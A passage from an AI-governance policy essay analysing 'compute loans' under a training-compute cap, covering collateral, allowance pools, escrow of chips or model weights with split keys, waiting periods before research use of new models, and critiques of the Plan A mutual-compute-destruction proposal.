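If developers traded allowances, the regulator could track the price and ask for more collateral when it rose. But with only a few traders, a borrower might be able to influence the price, and it might also refuse to provide more collateral. Utah asked the operator of a closed coal mine to add $195,000 to the $445,000 it had already provided, but the operator had gone bankrupt and never paid. A compute regulator would do better to set the collateral high at the start and return some of it if the price fell.

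A strategic lead is even harder to cover with a deposit. Suppose a developer believes that being first to automate AI research would be worth $20 billion, and is certain that the regime will collapse. To deter it, the regulator would need a deposit of $20 billion if forfeiture were certain, or $40 billion if the chance of forfeiture, s, were 50%. Few companies could provide that much, and one that could might value the lead more highly than the regulator had assumed. Limiting the size of the loan works better, because the limit applies however much the developer values the lead.

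### Large and small developers

Collateral costs a rich company less than it costs a start-up. Suppose two developers each need a $720 million deposit for a year, and the deposit earns 4% interest. A large company that can raise money at 5% loses $7.2 million. A start-up that has to pay 15% loses about $79 million, if anyone will lend to it. If the early run is worth $750 million to each of them and repayment would cost $720 million, borrowing is worthwhile only for the large company. A surety bond would not remove this disadvantage, because a surety would probably charge the start-up more or demand cash as security.

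The regulator could ask small developers for less collateral, but they may be the most likely to default. A start-up with few assets has little to lose from a fine, so F is low and the formula gives a higher collateral requirement. Asking small developers for less would also encourage the abuse that Lessmann and colleagues describe, in which a large company passes its debts to a small one that then goes bankrupt.

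Some coal states use bond pools, in which a company provides less security than restoring its mines may cost and pays a fee on each tonne of coal. The state can spend the pooled money on restoring mines that members abandon. A pool of AI developers could cover one start-up's failed repayment in the same way. Like a reserve built up from interest, the pool would be useless if the regime collapsed, and large companies might object to insuring their competitors.

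A simpler compromise is to require no collateral for very small loans, such as those up to 5% of a developer's own allowance, and full collateral for larger ones. A start-up could then recover from a failed run without finding hundreds of millions of dollars. The regulator would have to count companies under common ownership as one borrower, or a large developer could take out many small loans.

### What forfeited money could pay for

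If a borrower defaults while the cap is still in force, the regulator can use the deposit to buy allowances from other developers and cancel them. Cancelling 72 units would bring the industry's total training compute back to where repayment would have left it, because the developers that sold would train less in place of the borrower. The regulator might not find enough sellers, especially if developers knew it had to buy.

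If the regime collapses, there are no allowances left to cancel, and forfeited money cannot bring back the cap. The money could still pay for some of the work that a slower year would have allowed. A $720 million fund could rent computing time for safety researchers, pay for independent tests of new models, or help hospitals and power companies protect themselves against attacks that use AI. It could also pay to keep recording how much compute each developer uses, so that a later government restarting the regime would have data to work from.

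Some of the money could compensate developers that had banked allowances or lent them to others, which would give them a reason to trust the regime while it lasted. But compensation would leave less money for safety work, and it would not slow the borrower's next training run. To slow that run, the regulator would need to hold something the borrower trains with, such as its chips or model weights.

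## Holding allowances, chips or model weights in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party (the custodian) would hold the borrower's chips or model weights and release them only under agreed conditions. The table compares two forms of escrow with two related designs, lending from a pool, which requires no deposit from the borrower, and restricting use, which leaves the model with the borrower.

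| Design | Deposit | Holder | Condition for release | After a default | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled lending | Other developers' unused allowances | Regulator | An approved loan | Regulator deducts the debt from later allowances | Debt disappears, but total use has stayed within the cap |
| Chip escrow | Chips the borrower needs for later runs | Custodian with a warehouse or data centre | Repayment or a fixed date | Custodian keeps or sells the chips | Borrower gets the chips back unless the custodian can refuse |
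| Weight escrow | The model from the borrowed run | Several parties with shares of a key | Repayment or a fixed date | Model stays locked | Model stays locked only if enough parties refuse to open it |
| Use restriction | None | Borrower, with an auditor watching | Repayment or a fixed date | Regulator extends the restriction | Restriction ends |

None of these designs appears in a published plan for compute loans, so the comparison draws on proposals with other purposes.

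### A pool of unused allowances

The regulator can keep the industry within its cap by lending only what other developers will not use this year. Suppose A and B each have an allowance of 10 units, as in the first example, but B needs only 6. The regulator puts B's other 4 units in a pool and lends them to A. A then trains with 14 units and B with 6, so the total is still 20.

In year 2, A gives up 4 units. The regulator can either cancel them, which reduces the total to 16, or pass them to B, which can then train with 14 while A trains with 6. Passing them to B gives B a reason to contribute to the pool and to defend the regime until A repays.

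If the regime collapses before A repays, A keeps its gain, but the industry has never exceeded the cap. The public may still lose something, because without the pool B's spare units would have lapsed and the industry would have used only 16 units in year 1.

A pool is likely to be empty when developers most want to borrow. If a new technique makes everyone want a large run in the same year, nobody will have allowance to spare. B may also not know how much it needs until the autumn, which is too late for a developer whose run fails in February. The regulator could ask for binding forecasts halfway through the year. B might then waste its spare units to keep them from a rival, though a small payment for each pooled unit would discourage this.

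Pooling also does not limit the size of the largest run. A developer that borrowed 60 units from the pool would train the same 160-unit model as before, and the frontier would rise just as far. A regulator that worries mainly about the most capable model would still need to limit how much any one developer can borrow.

### Locking up chips

Suppose the borrower's training chips can do 200 units of work in year 2. If a custodian locks up 36% of them for the whole year, the rest can do only 128 units. In principle, locking up the chips would then be enough to repay the loan.

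The borrower needs the chips for the borrowed run, so the custodian cannot take them on the day of the loan. The custodian could collect them when the run ends, or the manufacturer could send part of the borrower's next order straight to the custodian. The contract should specify the deposit in operations per year rather than number of chips, because the borrower would otherwise hand over its oldest ones.

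The main weakness is that AI companies use many of their chips for work other than training. If the borrower has another 600 units' worth of chips serving customers, it can replace the locked 72 units by moving 12% of those chips to training. Auditors could catch this while the regime is in force, but after a collapse the company would lose some sales and could still complete the run. To physically limit training to 128 units, the custodian would have to lock up 672 of the company's 800 units, which would shut down most of its business. The borrower might also rent chips from a cloud company.

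Idle chips are expensive too. The custodian could reduce the waste by renting them to other companies to run finished models, but it would have to make sure nobody used them for training.

Locking up chips can even make the regime's collapse more dangerous. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. If a borrower replaces its locked chips and then gets the old ones back, it has 272 units' worth instead of 200. By the earlier formula, the extra chips are worth about two months of progress, so the regulator would also need to limit replacement purchases.

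### Joint custody of the weights

Custodians could hold the 160-unit model itself. The developer would have to train it in a data centre with controlled exits, because a deposit offers little security if the developer has kept another copy. The custodians would store the weights in encrypted form and split the key, for example into five shares, so that any three shares could rebuild it but two would reveal nothing.

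The custodians could seal the model or run it for customers on servers they control. Running it would let the developer earn revenue, but the model's outputs and the lessons from training would be outside the custodians' control. Sealing it would keep more under their control but give the developer little reason to borrow.

Model weights held in escrow lose value quickly as a deposit, because a locked model takes less compute to replace as algorithms improve. If the custodians destroyed the key six months after training, a borrower whose chips supply 200 units a year could train a replacement with about 92 units, which would take five and a half months. Locked weights are therefore poor security for a loan due in a year, and more useful for denying the borrower an early lead.

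Custody also creates a target for thieves. Even one company can find a model hard to protect. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said the delay was a precaution and no security incident had prompted it. A joint custodian would involve more people and buildings, although splitting the key means a thief would have to reach several of them.

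### What exists and what is still a proposal

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes between controlling where AI chips go and changing their design so that the hardware helps enforce rules. The first needs little new technology, but the second is at a much earlier stage.

| Component | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guarded storage with an inventory of chips | Available |
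| AI chips with encrypted memory and signed reports of their software | On sale |
| Keys split among several holders | In routine use outside AI |
| Repeating a data centre's work to check its records | Pilot on one rack of chips |
| Chips that stop without another government's permission | Proposed |
| Monitoring of nearly all large data centres | Proposed, with important parts missing |
| Joint custody of a frontier model's weights | No public example known |

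ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, splits control of the master key that protects the system. Several representatives from different countries must take part when ICANN uses it. That key is tiny and rarely needed, but a frontier model is very large, and thousands of chips may have to read it all day.

The pilot comes from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a system that records a data centre's network traffic and repeats some of the computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a related design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Network taps collect the evidence, and isolated machines examine it so the inspector does not learn the developer's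 secrets.

Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* proposes creating a way for developers to prove claims about a model without exposing sensitive information. In a compute loan, the borrower might use it to prove that its year 2 run used no more than 128 units without revealing its algorithms.

Estimates differ on how soon larger systems could be ready. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. Friedman is more sceptical, citing the plan's own assessment that work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers workable approaches possible but wants more research to reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise. A loan escrow would require less monitoring than Plan A, since the regulator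 would have to watch a few borrowers rather than almost every AI chip in the world.

### Restricting what the borrower may do with the model

The regulator could leave the model with the developer but forbid its use in AI research until repayment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a similar restriction for all frontier developers. One of its five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait considerably.

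Anthropic will try a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models followed after self-improvement took off, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

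The waits would have a modest effect, according to forecasting models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland thinks Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay matters less because other research continued, and in the model its effect is only two to three days.

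*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

A borrower under a waiting period would be in the same position. In the earlier example, repayment set the borrower back 3.0 months, or 1.9 months if it used the 160-unit model for research. The table applies the same assumptions to waiting periods of different lengths.

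| Wait before using the model for research | Setback from repayment |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 months |
| 14 days | 1.9 months |
| 60 days | 2.1 months |
| 90 days | 2.2 months |
| Until repayment, a year later | 3.0 months |

A 60-day wait therefore recovers less than a fifth of the lost setback. For repayment to have its full effect, a regulator would have to forbid research use until the debt was settled.

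Banning the use of the early model for research would delay the benefit for which some developers borrow, which may be an advantage. Suppose repayment costs $720 million. One developer expects its early model to bring in $800 million from customers and $100 million through faster research. Another expects $200 million from customers and $700 million through research. Without a ban, both borrow. If a ban removes the research benefit, the first developer still borrows but the second does not.

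The ban would be hard to police because employees could use the model through the company's public service or ask a contractor to do so. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a practical starting point. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The minimum might start at 10 days and rise to 90. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage, and a public body would confirm or cancel the exception.

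Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer could try to present a slightly altered model as a new one. The proposal deals with this by covering a whole family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. A compute regulator could apply the same rule to every model descended from the borrowed run. But hashes and auditors can only show what the developer has done. If the regime collapses, the borrower still has the weights and can immediately use them for research.

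### What makes a good hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson analysed deposits of this kind, which he called hostages, in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a supplier can make a part for $100 in an ordinary factory. A specialised factory would cut the cost to $80, but $60 of that is investment that is lost if the buyer cancels. The buyer promises to pay $80, and the supplier builds the factory only if it can rely on that promise.

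A hostage worth $60 to the buyer solves the problem. If the part turns out to be worth only $30, the buyer would lose $50 by accepting it at $80 and $60 by cancelling, so it accepts. This is efficient, because the supplier has to spend only another $20 to make the part. If the part is worth $10, the buyer cancels and forfeits the hostage, which is also efficient because the part would cost more to make than it is worth.

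Williamson also warned that the holder may prefer keeping the hostage to honoring the deal. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. The best hostage is therefore one that the giver values highly but the holder has little use for.

Frontier weights fail this test badly. A custodian could use them, sell them or hand them to its government, and so might look for a reason to declare a default. Chips are also easy to use or sell. A single share of a split key is much better, because it is useless to the custodian on its own but the developer needs it to recover its model. However, a forfeited share compensates nobody, whereas forfeited cash can pay for safety work.

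Parties can also exchange hostages. Williamson discussed Canadian oil companies that supplied each other in different regions, so each depended on the other to deliver. Plan A would put the United States and China in a similar position, with far more at stake.

### Mutual compute destruction

Under Plan A, as *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach. American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. China's data centres would be in Canada on the same terms, so each country would risk its own computing capacity by cheating.

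Tom Davidson objected to this in July 2026. The deal would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down, the speed-up would therefore be:

5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

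An explosion would run 25 times (5²) as fast in 2033 and about 600 times (5⁴) as fast in 2040, so one that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These multiples depend heavily on the estimate that each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times as fast. If each increase only tripled the speed, the multiples would be 9 and 81. Companies would also have published software techniques that the two governments had banned, and a defector could add to the danger by applying them all at once.

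Davidson accepts that mutual destruction is meant to prevent this, but doubts it would work. Detection might take days, and the explosion could be over by then. A defector could copy its weights elsewhere, disable the shutdown mechanisms and send troops to protect its data centres.

Davidson worries most that the other government would decide not to act. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Plan A needs China to be willing to destroy American data centres, but the same fear would stop China from doing so. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, and with them most of the physical economy. China might even fall further behind. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, and after the destruction the ratio of Chinese to American compute would drop from about 1:2 to 1:10.

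*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, adds that there would be no trigger as clear as a missile launch. A government would have to rely on experts who might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. It could also use the threat for unrelated reasons, for instance if it thought losing computers would hurt its rival's economy more than its own. A Plan A co-author replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the status quo.

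A fast intelligence explosion in 2040 could still be safer than a slow one in 2030 if researchers learn steadily during the pause how to align AI systems. The explosion also might not run at its maximum speed, because people and AI systems would have some influence over it. The case for waiting is weaker if the most important lessons about alignment come only from systems that the pause forbids. Davidson thinks the risk from greater speed depends on the starting point. If disaster were almost certain without a deal, greater speed would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a rapid explosion, the stored chips could create a new danger.

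Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software advance slowly. Governments could add chips later if they found reliable ways to control them, but few would agree to destroy chips they already had. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who had worked on the project favoured a similar variant and thought heavy compute restrictions might gain 15 to 30 years.

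A compute loan would involve fewer chips and a clearer trigger, since auditors can check whether a borrower used more than 128 units. But a regulator would find it similarly hard to destroy working chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, especially after the cap had ended. Keeping them locked is a more believable threat because it requires no action from the custodian.

### When the custodian's own government ends the regime

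Suppose an American agency holds the borrower's locked chips at the start of year 2. At the end of March, a government that wants faster AI progress repeals the cap and closes the agency. The borrower still owns the chips and the agency no longer has a legal reason to keep them, so an official releases them. By then the borrower has given up about 18 of the 72 units it owed, and it can use every chip for the rest of the year.

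A remote lock would offer no more protection if the government could order an American manufacturer to unlock the chips. The agency would also hand over its share of any key to the model. A national custodian can therefore protect the regulator against a borrower's default, but not against the custodian's own government.

A foreign custodian is harder to overrule, so the borrower is more likely to lose its deposit if the regime collapses and has less reason to borrow in the hope that it will.

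But the host country has its own interests. Friedman criticizes Plan A for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. The host might give in to American trade pressure or keep the chips for itself. Valuable equipment in an exposed place also creates what Friedman calls "use-it-or-lose-it pressures". A developer that saw relations worsening might try to get its chips out before the custodian could refuse. The United States might not let the deposit leave in the first place, since it controls exports of advanced chips and was willing in June 2026 to restrict foreigners' access to two models.

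Shares of a key are easier to place abroad than chips or weights. Suppose the developer, the American regulator, an American auditor and two foreign institutions hold one share each. If any three shares can unlock the model, the three American holders can unlock it without foreign agreement after the regime collapses. If four are required, the Americans need at least one foreign holder to agree, and the two foreign institutions still cannot unlock the model alone. In general, the number of holders within any one government's reach must be smaller than the number of shares needed.

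A stricter rule also makes it easier to block honest borrowers. If unlocking a model takes four of the five shares, any two holders can keep it locked after the developer has repaid, perhaps to extract a concession. Requiring all five would give every holder a veto, including a foreign company that competes with the borrower.

Release on a fixed date would limit that power. The custodians would not have to agree on whether the borrower had repaid, and could not delay the release to bargain for more. Cryptographers have built encryption that works this way. A network of independent organisations publishes a new key at regular intervals, and a file locked until a certain date opens with that date's key. A government could open the file early only if it controlled enough of the network. But if the network shut down before the release date, the developer might never recover its model.

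A fixed release date would be easier to enforce for weights than for chips, because encryption works regardless of who controls the building, whereas a government can send people to collect chips from any warehouse on its territory. But the date would hold only if the developer had no other copy of the weights. The weights would also unlock on that date even if the borrower had defaulted, so the regulator would still need penalties or cash to secure the debt. And once the cap had gone, the borrower could use its chips to train a replacement instead of waiting.
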